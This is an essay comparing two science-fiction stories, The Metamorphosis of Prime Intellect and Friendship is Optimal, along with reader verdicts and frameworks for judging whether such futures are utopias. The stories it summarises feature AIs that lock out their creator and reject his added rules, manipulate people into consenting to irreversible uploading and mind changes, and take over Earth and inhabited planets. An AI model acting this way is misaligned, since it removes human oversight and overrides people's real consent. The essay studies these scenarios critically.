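# Whether AI futures that grant every wish are utopias or horrors

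## The two stories and the worlds they describe

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002) and Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) are science fiction stories that are free to read online. In each, a programmer builds a machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine gains control over almost everything and uses that power to give people what they want, without end. Nobody in its care goes hungry or grows old. Readers disagree sharply about whether the results are paradises or catastrophes.

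A granted-wish future is a world in which a machine of near-unlimited power gives each person what they ask for or value. Such worlds are useful for thinking about what makes a life good because they remove the easy objections. In most imagined utopias, a critic can point to something that is still scarce or somebody who still gives orders. Here the machine supplies nearly everything, so a reader who still recoils has to work out what else a life needs. Whether such a future is a utopia or a horror depends a good deal on the details, which differ between the two stories. Williams's machine, Prime Intellect, acts on what people say, while Iceman's machine, CelestAI, acts on what she infers about their minds.

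### Prime Intellect

Williams, a programmer from New Orleans, outlined the story in 1982 as a college student but had no ending, so he put it away. He wrote the novel in bursts during 1994 and 1995, which by his own estimate took about fourteen days in total. Kuro5hin, a website about technology and culture, first published it in 2002. Kuro5hin closed for good in 2016, but Williams still hosts the complete text on his own site and sells a printed edition. He warns readers there about extreme sex and violence. The warning is fair, since some of the book is hard to get through, and much of the suffering in it happens to people who requested it. Readers don't need the details to judge the world he describes.

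In Williams's story, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds a series of talking, learning computers and gives each of them Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a machine to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second makes it obey humans unless obeying would mean harming someone. The Third makes it protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. The laws also help Lawrence prevent military use of the computers, because he has built them so deeply into the software that it would probably stop working without them.

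Prime Intellect is the largest of these computers. A company called ChipTec pays for it and supplies new chips that communicate instantly through the Correlation Effect, a fictional quirk of quantum physics. Williams's *Technical Background* dates the computer's construction to around 1988, in a history slightly different from the real one.

ChipTec threatens to dismantle Prime Intellect within two months unless it proves to have a practical use, so Prime Intellect looks for one. It studies the test data on the Correlation Effect and, in under a minute, works out a new physics that lets it move matter at will. Then it scans the neighbourhood and finds a hospital, where the heart of Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old patient full of tumours, has just stopped. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has for years been stealing her painkillers to trade for cocaine, so Caroline's chart shows a morphine tolerance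 she does not have. Another nurse, relying on the chart, has given her a massive overdose.

Under the First Law, Prime Intellect cannot let her die. It restarts her heart, takes the morphine out of her body molecule by molecule and removes the cancer. It lacks the computing power to finish the job, so it copies its own circuits into some spare silicon and then keeps copying. Everything that follows in the novel results from this rescue, in which the machine does what its maker told it to do, without any malfunction.

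Lawrence has a few minutes in which he might stop it. Using the Debugger, the program for editing the machine's concepts, he adds two prohibitions. Prime Intellect may not alter a human being without permission, and may not interpret the contents of a human mind to understand or predict what the person will do. He then tries to forbid it to change anyone's surroundings without permission. The machine rejects that rule because it is already saving Caroline and the rule would get in the way. Lawrence considers tripping the circuit breakers in the basement but can't bring himself to do it. Prime Intellect soon locks him out, and from then on he can inspect its mind but not change it.

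His ban on reading minds means the machine has to rely on what people tell it. It grants their stated wishes, whether or not getting them does people any good.

The characters remember these first hours as the Night of Miracles. Soon after, in the Change, Prime Intellect rewrites the universe, storing it as a record of the properties that matter to human beings instead of running it as atoms. This takes far less capacity, so the machine can attend to every person at every moment. Humanity now lives in what the characters call Cyberspace, where death and scarcity are gone. People can ask for their own planet or a different body. Some turn themselves into animals, and others give up bodies altogether. By the time the main action begins, nearly six hundred years later, humans have had so many children that they outnumber the combined populations of about four hundred inhabited worlds.

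Most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, as Lawrence remarks, but Caroline isn't. She has a young, healthy body and can have whatever she likes, but finds no meaning in any of it. Late in the book, she tells the machine that to be human, a person needs something to fight or to work for, and that in Cyberspace there is only time to pass.

Caroline responds to this emptiness by inventing the Death Contract, under which Prime Intellect agrees not to rescue a person from danger until the moment of death, when it restores them to full health. People who die this way for sport, as elaborately and painfully as they can, call themselves death jockeys, and Caroline is their acknowledged queen. According to the fan encyclopaedia Fandom, Prime Intellect permits the practice only reluctantly.

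Williams expresses the reluctance as a ratio, which Lawrence calls the Action Potential. To weigh a possible action under one of the Three Laws, Prime Intellect divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting. If the ratio falls below one, it has to act. When a death jockey changes her mind partway through, the ratio drops to about 1.06, which is just high enough for the contract to hold.

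It failed once, when Caroline used a contract with no time limit to take revenge on AnneMarie. AnneMarie lost her mind and ended up doing nothing but having Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of her brain. Producing pleasure directly in the brain, without the things that normally cause it, is called wireheading. Many others in Cyberspace do the same. They get around the ban on mind-reading by asking Prime Intellect to stimulate one particular nerve cell after another, since it treats each request as an ordinary physical order. After AnneMarie's collapse, the figure for the contracts fell to 0.99, and Prime Intellect raised it again by requiring a time limit in every contract.

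Caroline finally acts when she learns that the Change had other victims. Hundreds of worlds had life when Prime Intellect rewrote the universe, and none of them is running now. She sets out to confront Lawrence, who lives alone on a small planet and keeps visitors away with a puzzle so dangerous that only eight people have solved it in two centuries. She ignores the puzzle, builds a boat, and rows and sails for 186 days.

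Lawrence disappoints her. He has no power over Prime Intellect and has spent six centuries watching its numbers for signs of danger. He tells her the alien worlds are "inactive", not erased, but admits they will probably never be restarted. His definition of "human" left out animals and aliens, so Prime Intellect has no obligations to the aliens. It regards them as a threat because they might one day learn to do to humanity what it has done to them. Lawrence has argued with it for centuries without changing its mind.

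Caroline bases her argument on the same definition. Prime Intellect has no firm test for who counts as human once people can drop their bodies and rebuild their brains. If the wireheads are no longer people, the machine has in effect let them die. Lawrence shows her the Action Potential for undoing the Change, which once stood at 37, fell to about 12 when AnneMarie broke down, and has since drifted to 4.6. Caroline tells the machine directly that she has not considered herself human since the Change, and the number drops to 3.8. When she adds that it is already too late for people like AnneMarie, it drops to 3.2. She compares wireheading to a black hole, since those who fall in never come out, and argues that in an endless life everyone must fall in eventually. By the time she concludes that the Change will therefore cause more death than it prevented, the figure has settled at 1.12.

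Lawrence had warned her that the machine no longer had the resources to reverse the Change, and that forcing it to try would most likely crash it permanently. He joins her anyway. He says he agrees with her, which brings the number to 1.002, and then asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his pleasure centres, one nerve cell at a time. The number on the screen drops to 0.999, and the world collapses.

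In the last chapter Lawrence and Caroline wake naked and young on an Earth with no other people and no trace of anything people built. They walk to the Ozarks, the hill country of Arkansas and Missouri, have children and try to begin the human race again. Lawrence dies forty-two years after the fall of the machine. Caroline dies thirty-one years after him, having told the story to her eldest daughter and sworn her to secrecy. Taken at face value, the escape from Cyberspace kills almost everyone who lived there.

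Williams suggests another reading in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, where he says the pair might wake up in Cyberspace in a ninth chapter he never wrote. The empty Earth would then be something the machine made to give people what they need when what they ask for has failed them. His unfinished sequel starts from that assumption, as he explains in *So what happend [sic] to the Transmigration?* The published novel doesn't settle which reading is right, so readers have to decide whether Caroline won.

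### CelestAI

Iceman is the pen name of a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In November 2012 he posted *Friendship is Optimal* on FIMFiction, an archive of fan fiction about the cartoon series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Other LessWrong members had helped him edit the story. The cartoon is set in Equestria, a land of talking ponies ruled by Princess Celestia.

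In the summary on TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, *Equestria Online*, to profit from the cartoon's unexpected audience. It hires Hofvarpnir Studios, whose chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on artificial intelligence. Hanna builds an artificial Princess Celestia, CelestAI, to run the game and gives her a single drive, which is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

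Hanna takes the word "values" seriously. CelestAI studies her players, at first through the cheap tablets they play on, and infers what each one cares about, including things they would never think to say. The phrase about friendship and ponies limits how CelestAI can satisfy those values. She may satisfy a person's love of mathematics or of praise, but only in Equestria, among ponies.

Nothing in CelestAI's goal confines her to a game. A blog post on FIMFiction, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), describes the type of machine she represents as one that pursues a single explicit goal further than its makers would like and makes itself more intelligent because intelligence helps. (The post's main point is that no system of its day, including GPT, worked this way.) CelestAI reasons that she can satisfy people's values much better if they live all the time in Equestria, where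 she controls everything around them, than if they visit for a few hours after work.

So she develops uploading, in which a machine takes a person's brain apart while recording its structure, and the person wakes in Equestria as a mind running on CelestAI's computers. The process destroys the body and cannot be reversed. The story follows David, a young man and early player of the game, who uploads and becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks. Hanna eventually uploads too.

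Hanna has built in a safeguard that forbids CelestAI from uploading people, or altering their minds afterwards, without their consent. But CelestAI is far better at persuasion than the people she asks, and according to TV Tropes, she can eventually arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant they were at first.

An uploaded person lives in a shard, a private or semi-private world that CelestAI builds around them. Two people who knew each other on Earth can share one if that satisfies the values of both. Otherwise, she fills the shard with ponies she creates. These ponies think and feel, and she designs each one to suit the resident it will live beside, as a friend, rival or lover. Light Sparks, for example, comes to love Butterscotch, a pony CelestAI created for him.

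Uploading also changes residents' minds, since someone who has always walked on two legs needs a mind that can manage four. Later, CelestAI proposes further changes wherever a person's habits or feelings stand in the way of satisfaction, and residents tend to agree. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the discussion forum for another science-fiction setting, the Eldraeverse, describes the outcome as most of humanity surviving as minds recognisably descended from their former selves. The post calls this extraordinarily lucky, given how carelessly people in the story build such machines, but favours tighter rules on consent.

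Earth's population shrinks as people upload. Those who refuse watch civilisation slowly collapse, which gives them another reason to say yes. When there is nobody left to ask, CelestAI dismantles the planet and turns it into machinery for running Equestria. She then spreads through space in search of more material. Her goal covers only the values of humans, as Hanna defined "human" for her, so she also harvests planets whose inhabitants fall outside that definition. The residents go on living happily in their shards and know little or nothing of this. Iceman ends the story there, with no character like Caroline to bring the system down and no sign that anyone inside wants one.

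### The two worlds compared

Both machines take over by following their instructions, and both use a definition of "human" that excludes alien minds. The worlds differ on most other points that affect whether a reader would want to live in them.

| | Prime Intellect's Cyberspace | CelestAI's Equestria |
|---|---|---|
| What people get | What they ask for in words, short of permanent death or harm to someone who has not agreed to it | What CelestAI infers will satisfy their values, always through friendship and ponies |
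| Who decides | Each person, by asking; the machine refuses where the First Law overrides the request, and nobody can change its rules | CelestAI, who needs consent to upload people or alter their minds and is very good at getting it |
| Whether one can die or leave | Death lasts only an instant, under a Death Contract; nobody can leave until Caroline and Lawrence crash the machine | Residents do not die, and no one can return to a human body |
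| Who else lives there | All of humanity and its descendants, including death jockeys, wireheads and people without bodies | Other uploaded people, in shared shards, and ponies made to suit a particular resident |
| What becomes of everyone outside | No human remains outside; about four hundred living worlds sit in storage, inactive | Those who refuse live through the collapse of civilisation; CelestAI uses Earth and other planets, some of them inhabited, as raw material |

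## How readers have judged the two worlds, and against what they compare them

Readers have judged these worlds in star ratings, book reviews, wiki entries and forum arguments. This isn't a representative sample, because people choose whether to post, and those with strong feelings post more. Many of those who discuss *Friendship is Optimal* were interested in artificial intelligence or cartoon ponies before they read it. So the comments don't show what share of humanity would accept CelestAI's offer. They are better evidence of why readers judge the worlds as they do, and some readers who describe the same world in opposite words want much the same things.

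### Verdicts on CelestAI's Equestria

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls in *MLP*, his long review of the cartoon series, that the story split readers about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. He gives no count, so this is only an impression. He describes the typical reaction as being that Equestria would be hell, but still better than the world today.

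Calling Equestria "hell" and still choosing it makes little sense if "hell" means the worst place imaginable. It makes more sense if the reader is comparing Equestria with something very good when calling it hell, and with the present when choosing it.

In an online argument about the story, one reader called Equestria a utopia because much of what is valuable in the world survives there and lots of people seem satisfied with the result. The reader would choose CelestAI's world over this one as it currently is, but added that this did not make it the best possible world. It only required giving up fairly few cherished values compared with where the present world is likely to end up.

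The critic on the other side had written a short dialogue to explain why the story seemed dystopian. Its machine is supposedly safer than CelestAI because it obeys direct commands, keeps the law and never lies. A man called B doesn't want it to destroy his brain, so it scans him harmlessly and sets up his copy in a simulated paradise. A week later it returns for the atoms in his body. It argues that the resources B would use in an ordinary lifetime could give the copy eons of happiness, and that the copy is begging him to agree. B orders the machine to stop persuading him. It obeys, then mentions a prediction about what may happen to other copies of him if he refuses.

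The critic thinks that any machine which adds up happiness, and counts copies as much as originals, will keep finding reasons to sacrifice the original. The dialogue works less well as an attack on Equestria, because CelestAI's uploading never leaves an original to sacrifice. Still, it explains the unease of readers who accept each step of her reasoning but dislike her conclusion. By the end, the critic agreed that the two of them had wasted effort on the meaning of "utopia", but still thought the story's ending was bad. Given CelestAI's power, the critic said, the people in the story were lucky it wasn't worse.

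Other readers in the same discussion disagreed about uploading. One called destructive uploading murder or suicide. On this view, a person goes to sleep and never wakes, and the pony who remembers being that person is somebody else. Others replied that a copy with the same memories and sense of continuity is the same person, just as someone who wakes in the morning is the person who went to bed. A reader who holds the first view has reason to be horrified, since CelestAI's triumph then includes the death of almost everyone on Earth, however happy the ponies who replace them are.

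One participant went beyond calling Equestria tolerable and said that people should probably aim for something like it. This reader thought that very powerful AI was mostly inevitable and that far worse outcomes were possible. The opponent of destructive uploading replied that death is the same whatever causes it.

A milder endorsement came at the end of a thread in which people jokingly argued about whether CelestAI is more likely to be invented than a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. One commenter said CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome that they could live with, and suspected that the most likely outcome might not be as good. The remark doesn't deserve much weight because the thread was full of pony jokes, but the comparison between CelestAI and the most likely outcome is serious and comes up often.

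TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page where editors collect reactions on which opinions may differ, makes the bluntest case for horror. Under "Misaimed Fandom", an editor notes that some people needed to be told that the story is supposed to be cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. Under "Nightmare Fuel", editors list CelestAI's ability to manoeuvre almost anyone into consenting, the experience of those who stayed behind, and whatever inhabited planets went through as she harvested them. The entries are anonymous and undated, and the one about cosmic horror gives no source for what the story is "supposed" to be. That entry is also decent evidence for the other side, since nobody would have needed the explanation if the story had not made some readers want to live in CelestAI's world.

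One essayist noticed the same effect in 2025, writing that the story is nominally horror but mainly makes readers long for pony heaven. He calls it quasi-utopian, partly because CelestAI's custom social circles would spare people from constantly facing a being better than them at everything.

The Eldraeverse author, whose post *Friendship is Optimal* dates from April 2016, also takes a position between the two camps, but for a different reason. He considers the story a perfect example of what happens when the makers of a godlike machine get only the tiniest detail wrong. He finds some of the consequences horrifying, above all that CelestAI creates thinking beings as a means of satisfying others, without first checking whether the values she serves are sane or ethical. But he has no patience with commenters who think that uploading breaks a person's identity. He calls humanity lucky because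 he is comparing Hanna with everyone else who might try to build such a machine.

The ponies may help readers keep some distance from the story. When one forum user suggested it as an introduction to the risks of AI, because its future is almost right, another objected that people who don't watch the cartoon would miss most of what makes it inspiring or fun. The first user thought the strangeness was an advantage, because ponies are odd enough that the story reads as someone else's wish-fulfilment, and readers can ask what is wrong with it without defending a fantasy of their own. But Gwern thinks people like the cartoon's Equestria because its characters keep growing, opening shops and overcoming their fears, and he describes it as a utopia people want to live in. Fans therefore came to Iceman's story with some affection for the place where CelestAI puts people.

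### Verdicts on Prime Intellect's Cyberspace

Williams's novel has about six thousand ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. Around three quarters of them are four or five stars, and about 8 per cent are one or two. These are ratings of the book, so they don't show whether readers approve of Cyberspace or of Caroline's decision to end it.

The written reviews vary widely, though they judge the novel rather than whether the reviewer would choose to live in Cyberspace. In December 2025 a reviewer named Brian recommended the book while disagreeing with most of what he took to be its message. Another reader, who goes by Science and Fiction, gave it a long and unhappy review in February 2025, admiring the two chapters that deal most closely with the machine but finding the rest an excuse for gore. A reviewer in July 2018 had expected a book about artificial intelligence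 and complained of getting pornography instead.

Some reviewers accept Caroline's complaint. Kristóf Gazsó wrote in February 2021 that the book's cruelty is meant to show that even a benevolent machine doing its best for humanity would produce complete meaninglessness and, in the end, misery. Paweł wrote in February 2017, "The paradise is hell. Immortality is death." Ahmed's review of March 2016 gives a fuller argument, that people need to work towards something to be happy. In his view, once food, drink and sex are guaranteed, people have only work and achievement left, and Prime Intellect takes those away too by doing anything on request. He sees support for this in the characters who go back to economies of artificial scarcity, in which people pretend that things are hard to get.

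In June 2019, Matheus called Caroline the real villain. He wrote that she killed billions or perhaps trillions of people because she was feeling moody, and that the book never shows that the others were as depressed as she was. Most seem to have adapted well. He considered the world perfect and accused the novel of the naturalistic fallacy, by which he meant treating the old human condition as good because it was natural.

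Matheus's claim about the other inhabitants is well supported. Lawrence says the same, and the novel focuses on death jockeys and wireheads. The number of dead is less certain, since it depends on whether the empty Earth of the last chapter is real. Matheus probably underestimates Caroline's difficulty when he says that she could simply have asked Prime Intellect to remove her sense of emptiness. Lawrence's ban on mind-reading rules that out, and getting around the ban leads to wireheading.

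Gavin, in a review posted in November 2022, rejects both Cyberspace and Caroline's reasons for wanting to destroy it. He calls her a failure who has learned no wisdom in six hundred years and finds meaning only in doing the opposite of what the machine wants. He distrusts the novel because it shows the hundred or so most monstrous and maladapted people and leaves out how the trillions of others live. He does not believe that scientists would run out of questions within a month, as they do in the book, and he is sure that mathematicians never would. But he thinks the novel is a good picture of how a machine that is 90 per cent right about human values could still be terrible.

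A similar complaint appears in *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014), on software engineer Uros Nedic's blog. Hugo Sereno Ferreira posted almost the same text on Goodreads the same day, so the two posts should count as one opinion, whoever wrote it. The reviewer contrasts Williams with Greg Egan, an Australian novelist whose immortal societies find reasons to exist without death. He finds Williams's future simplistic by comparison because it reduces human drives to basic urges. As an atheist, he is also amused that so many people hope for endless bliss from religion but recoil when a machine offers it.

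Readers who reject Caroline's solution don't always offer an alternative. William Hertling, who writes novels about artificial intelligence, said in January 2012 that the ending satisfies Caroline but probably wouldn't satisfy most people, because she is so flawed. In March 2016, Alicia Mogollon said only that she hoped she would have reacted to Prime Intellect very differently. Neither describes what a good life in Cyberspace would be like.

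### What the authors have said they meant

Readers often try to settle the matter by appealing to the author. That doesn't get them very far with either story.

Williams's sympathy for Caroline's complaint seems real. Ahmed says that Williams, in his commentary about writing the novel, develops the idea that people need to work and achieve things. But Gavin insists in his Goodreads review that Williams is not a primitivist, even if the book is. He says Williams worries about where technology is going and wrote the novel to try out one hypothesis, that people are losing their authenticity, freedom to act and need to struggle. Williams's unwritten ninth chapter, in which the empty Earth is the machine's work, also suggests that he doesn't rule out a machine providing a good life.

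Iceman's LessWrong announcement of *Friendship is Optimal* describes it as a story about an optimizer programmed to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. It doesn't indicate whether readers should want to live under such a machine.

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, published on the story's eleventh anniversary in November 2023, he calls the story a product of its time that did not predict how things turned out. A decade earlier, he explains, people expected an AI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. They thought its programmers would probably get the formula wrong because human values are complex and fragile.

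Hanna's "friendship and ponies" fits that expectation, since the formula comes close to what people value but misses part of it. Iceman therefore presumably regarded Equestria as a failure of some kind. But a world can fall short of what its builder should have aimed for and still be much nicer than the one it replaced. The anniversary post is about how AI gets built, and whether Light Sparks has a good life doesn't depend on whether Iceman is right about that.

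### Three baselines

Readers of these stories judge the worlds against at least three alternatives, or baselines: today's world, human extinction and the best world possible. They seldom say which one they have in mind.

The reader who preferred Equestria to the present used today's world as the standard of comparison. So did Matheus, when he set Prime Intellect's paradise against hunger, anxiety and pain. This standard is ambiguous because today's world will change. Someone can compare Equestria with an ordinary day in the present, which means judging the quality of life in each, or with the present and everything likely to follow, which also means guessing at the chances of war, progress and disaster. The reader who preferred Equestria made both comparisons within a few sentences.

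People who think a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone naturally compare these worlds with extinction, and almost any world with happy people in it looks good by that comparison. This is why the Eldraeverse author can call CelestAI's subjects lucky despite being horrified by her methods. The commenter who could live with CelestAI made a similar comparison, but with the most likely result of building such a machine, which might or might not be extinction.

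Readers judge the two worlds much more harshly when they compare them with the best world that such a powerful machine could have made. Gavin complains that nobody in Cyberspace learns anything despite having a god for a teacher, and the 2014 reviewer compares Williams's immortals unfavorably with Egan's. The critic with the dialogue calls Equestria suboptimal by this standard and separately claims that it is bad.

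Sorting the verdicts by what readers compare the worlds against resolves some disagreements and helps show what the others are about. Matheus and Gazsó both seem to compare Cyberspace with ordinary human life, but Matheus thinks it is far better and Gazsó thinks it ends in misery. They may disagree about how people would react to having everything, or about how much a painless life is worth without a purpose.

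### Grading futures more finely

Many possible futures fall between utopia and dystopia. One writer on the risks of AI sorted possible futures into seven grades that a collaborator had suggested. A future's grade depends on what becomes of the whole region of space that humanity could reach.

| Grade | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | It achieves at least 95 per cent of its potential value |
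| Weak utopia | It loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid, merely human civilisations, where people have more protection and more satisfying lives |
| Pretty good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as filling the same space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | It is worse again, though no worse than an empty universe, and contains plenty of conscious experience |
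| Unconscious meh | It falls in the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

All three baselines fall on this scale. The best possible world is at the top. An empty universe, which is roughly what extinction would leave if no one else is out there, separates the tolerable futures from the dystopias. A future with many more lives like today's, spread across the stars, is at the bottom of "pretty good".

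In one of the futures the writer graded, humanity never builds a superintelligence, and neither aliens nor their machines conquer it. The writer's rough guesses work out at about a 14 per cent chance of a strong utopia and a 68 per cent chance of a weak one. Yet the writer also says that ending up in this future would be a huge tragedy, given how good things could have been. One person with a single set of values is thus describing the same future as both a probable utopia and a tragedy, a pattern that also appears in the arguments about Equestria.

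Some readers had trouble with the scale. One started to fill in their own estimates but gave up, unsure whether "value" meant their own values or some average of everybody's. They were also unsure whose thoughts should count if the answer depended on what people would want after more thought. They were told to use their own idea of what is good, and that a useful way to describe this idea is extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. This makes the scale usable, but it also means that two people can put the same world in different rows without either having misread it. Whether their answers would converge after enough thought is a separate dispute.

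A sympathetic reader could argue that CelestAI's world is a weak utopia. She turns matter into computers on an enormous scale and uses them to run happy lives with very little pointless misfortune. But a weak utopia also requires that people become more fully themselves without anyone forcing them down a set path. CelestAI's residents live where she puts them, as ponies, and she proposes changes to their minds until they are satisfied. A reader bothered by this might lower Equestria's grade to "pretty good". One who thinks the ponies' contentment is worth very little might lower it to "conscious meh", and one who counts the inhabited planets she dismantled might go lower still.

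Prime Intellect's world is harder to judge because Williams shows so little of it. If most people are as happy as Matheus supposes, Cyberspace is at least "pretty good" for them. Caroline behaves as if she thinks it is worse than an empty universe.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argue that the top of such a scale is much harder to reach than it looks. They imagine a future that most people would call a utopia. Its inhabitants are free, peaceful and extremely happy, there is very little suffering, and the natural world has recovered. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on most plausible moral views, even this future could miss nearly all of the value it might have had.

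Part of their argument comes from history. Past societies that thought well of themselves practised slavery or treated women as property, and few of their members noticed anything wrong. A comfortable future society might make an equally serious error, and its citizens could be perfectly happy and never find out. The error might concern, for example, digital minds, how many people there should be, or what to do with the resources of other solar systems.

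MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the worth of a future may behave more like a product of separate factors than a sum, so that failure on one factor greatly reduces the total instead of removing only that factor's share. If a society achieves 90 per cent on four factors but only 10 per cent on a fifth, the average is 74 per cent, while the product is under 7 per cent.

How much this should worry someone depends on their moral views. For people who think value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a delightful civilisation that stayed on one planet would lose almost all the value it could have created. People who think value levels off once everybody has a good life will see a much smaller loss, unless they also believe that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for certain wrongs.

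CelestAI wastes very little matter, so she avoids the most obvious way of losing value, but she makes Hanna's choices permanent. If it was a mistake to confine everyone to Equestria, or to exclude most alien minds from the definition of "human", nobody inside can correct it, and she repeats it on every planet she converts. A reader persuaded by MacAskill and Moorhouse could agree that the residents are delighted with their lives and still think their world achieves only a few per cent of the value that was possible.

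### An illustration with numbers

This invented example shows how to tell a quarrel over words from a difference in values. Three readers, Ann, Ben and Cora, agree about everything that happens in *Friendship is Optimal*. They score today's world, imagined as simply carrying on, and CelestAI's world on a scale from 0 for human extinction to 100 for the best possible world.

| Reader | Today's world | CelestAI's world | What they call CelestAI's world |
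|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 60 | A utopia |
| Ben | 20 | 60 | A catastrophe |
| Cora | 20 | −10 | A catastrophe |

Ann calls CelestAI's world a utopia because it is 40 points better than today's. Ben calls it a catastrophe because it is 40 points worse than the best world and can't be reversed. They could argue for a long time, and to a listener, Ben and Cora would seem to be on the same side.

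Now offer each of them a choice between CelestAI's world for certain and a gamble. The gamble has a probability *p* of producing the best possible world, and otherwise it ends in extinction. Its expected value, which is the average of the two results weighted by their chances, is

100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 100*p*.

CelestAI's world is worth 60 to Ann and the gamble is worth 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of the best world, so she should gamble if *p* is more than 60 per cent. Ben has the same numbers, so he should do the same.

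Ann and Ben also agree about whether to switch CelestAI on. Suppose the attempt has a probability *q* of leading to her world and otherwise kills everyone. The attempt is then worth 60*q*, compared with 20 for leaving things alone, so both should try it if *q* is more than one third. At even odds, Ben would switch her on, as Ann would, even though he tells everyone that success would be a catastrophe.

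If Ann and Ben choose by expected value, they would also make the same choice in any other gamble among these four outcomes, because they give each outcome the same score. If Ben were more afraid of risk than Ann, he might choose differently, but then they would differ in their attitudes to risk, not only over the word "utopia".

Cora values CelestAI's world at −10, and for her the gamble is never worth less than 0. So whatever the value of *p*, she would take the gamble rather than switch CelestAI on, even if *p* were zero and extinction were certain. Since she agrees with Ann and Ben about the facts, her different choices must come from different values.

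Caroline acts much as Cora would when she risks crashing Prime Intellect with almost all of humanity inside. But her case is less pure than Cora's, because she also expects everyone to end up wireheading, which she counts as death. If she is right, she is choosing between a quick extinction and a slow one. A reader who shared her values but expected most people to avoid wireheading might have left Prime Intellect running.

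Differences between scores above zero can also matter. Someone convinced by MacAskill and Moorhouse might give CelestAI's world a 2 instead of a 60, and would then take the gamble whenever the best world had more than a 2 per cent chance. If the chance were 10 per cent, this reader would risk everyone's life rather than settle for Equestria, which would appal both Ann and Ben.

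## Wishes, desires and values: what exactly is being granted

Readers often describe both machines as giving people what they want. That phrase can mean several different things, and a machine powerful enough to deliver any of them could deliver one without the others.

Prime Intellect, the AI in Williams's novel, acts on requests. According to the publisher's description, it provides for "every stated human desire", though the Three Laws limit which requests it grants. Lawrence explains to Caroline that once people could give up their bodies, the machine came to define a human being as something that has desires, asks for help with them and then has more. Caroline calls this circular. The Laws require the machine to serve humans, and it now recognises humans as the things it serves. The definition is also a poor fit for people who get everything at once, such as the wireheads.

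CelestAI treats a request as one piece of evidence among many about what a person values. Residents of Equestria don't normally die, but according to TV Tropes she lets a few die if they ask and she is convinced that death would satisfy their values. She also acts on values that people haven't put into words. Newcomers can walk on four legs immediately, but Light Sparks has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values learning that way. Her theme limits her much as the Three Laws limit Prime Intellect, but she sometimes finds a compromise. Ponies are vegetarian, so she grows meat-flavoured plants for residents who would miss the taste.

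### From stated wishes to extrapolated volition

A stated wish is what a person asks for. An actual desire is what the person wants, whether or not they have said so or even noticed. An informed desire is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong, describes someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Her stated wish is for box A, but her actual desire is for the diamond, and she would want box B if she knew the diamond was there.

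Extrapolated volition goes further than informed desire because it also supposes that the person thinks faster and is more like the person they wish they were. The last condition matters because information alone doesn't remove desires that people regret. A smoker who knows every fact about tobacco may still want a cigarette, while the person he wishes he were would not. Yudkowsky proposed the idea for humanity as a whole, which raises the question of whether different people's extrapolated volitions would agree.

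Caroline asks for Death Contracts, among other things, and gets them, but she lacks what Williams's jacket copy calls "the sense that her life has meaning".

Caroline's actual desire is clearer in how she crosses Lawrence's planet. She finds a crashed spaceship with a huge computer at its core, made of the same circuit boards as the original Prime Intellect. A visitor who repairs it can fly to Lawrence. Caroline works this out in the captain's chair but refuses, because waking the copy would feel like approving of Prime Intellect and its methods. Instead, she welds an outrigger canoe out of empty cylinders and rows it in bouts of five thousand strokes. She seems to want a goal that she can reach only by her own effort.

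Paul Samuel, reviewing Williams's novel, attributes Caroline's behaviour to a contrary temperament and says she "most wants what she can't have". If he is right, no machine could satisfy her, because she would stop wanting whatever it gave her. If she instead wants something to work for, a machine could help by leaving some things undone, as CelestAI does with Light Sparks's magic. Her months at sea support the second reading, because hard work absorbs her completely even though she knows someone designed the planet as a game.

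New facts change some of what she wants. She stops being angry at Lawrence when she learns that he can't control the machine. But she still wants to end the Change after everything he tells her, including his warning about a permanent crash, so her desire is informed, at least about the risk to herself.

Her extrapolated volition is harder to guess. A wiser Caroline might still want to end Cyberspace, or she might prefer to stay there with most of Prime Intellect's help switched off. Prime Intellect can't find out which, because Lawrence has forbidden it to look.

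Lars, in Iceman's story, is a good test case. He makes money from *Equestria Online* but despises its ponies as girly, and according to TV Tropes he goes along with the uploading business for the money and the credit. He says he wants to be rich, but he actually wants what money buys. He says as much when so many people have emigrated that his fortune is becoming worthless, complaining that he can't spend it on making himself happy. CelestAI gets him drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently by putting a lot of real alcohol into his blood, which makes him easier to talk into uploading.

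Lars becomes a pony called Hoppy Times. He spends most of his time drinking and having sex, in a shard with nearly a hundred mares to every stallion, but his first month is still terrible. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy being a pony, and that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange for him to decide he wanted the change. She stares at him until he realises that she did. He asks for the alteration and she makes it.

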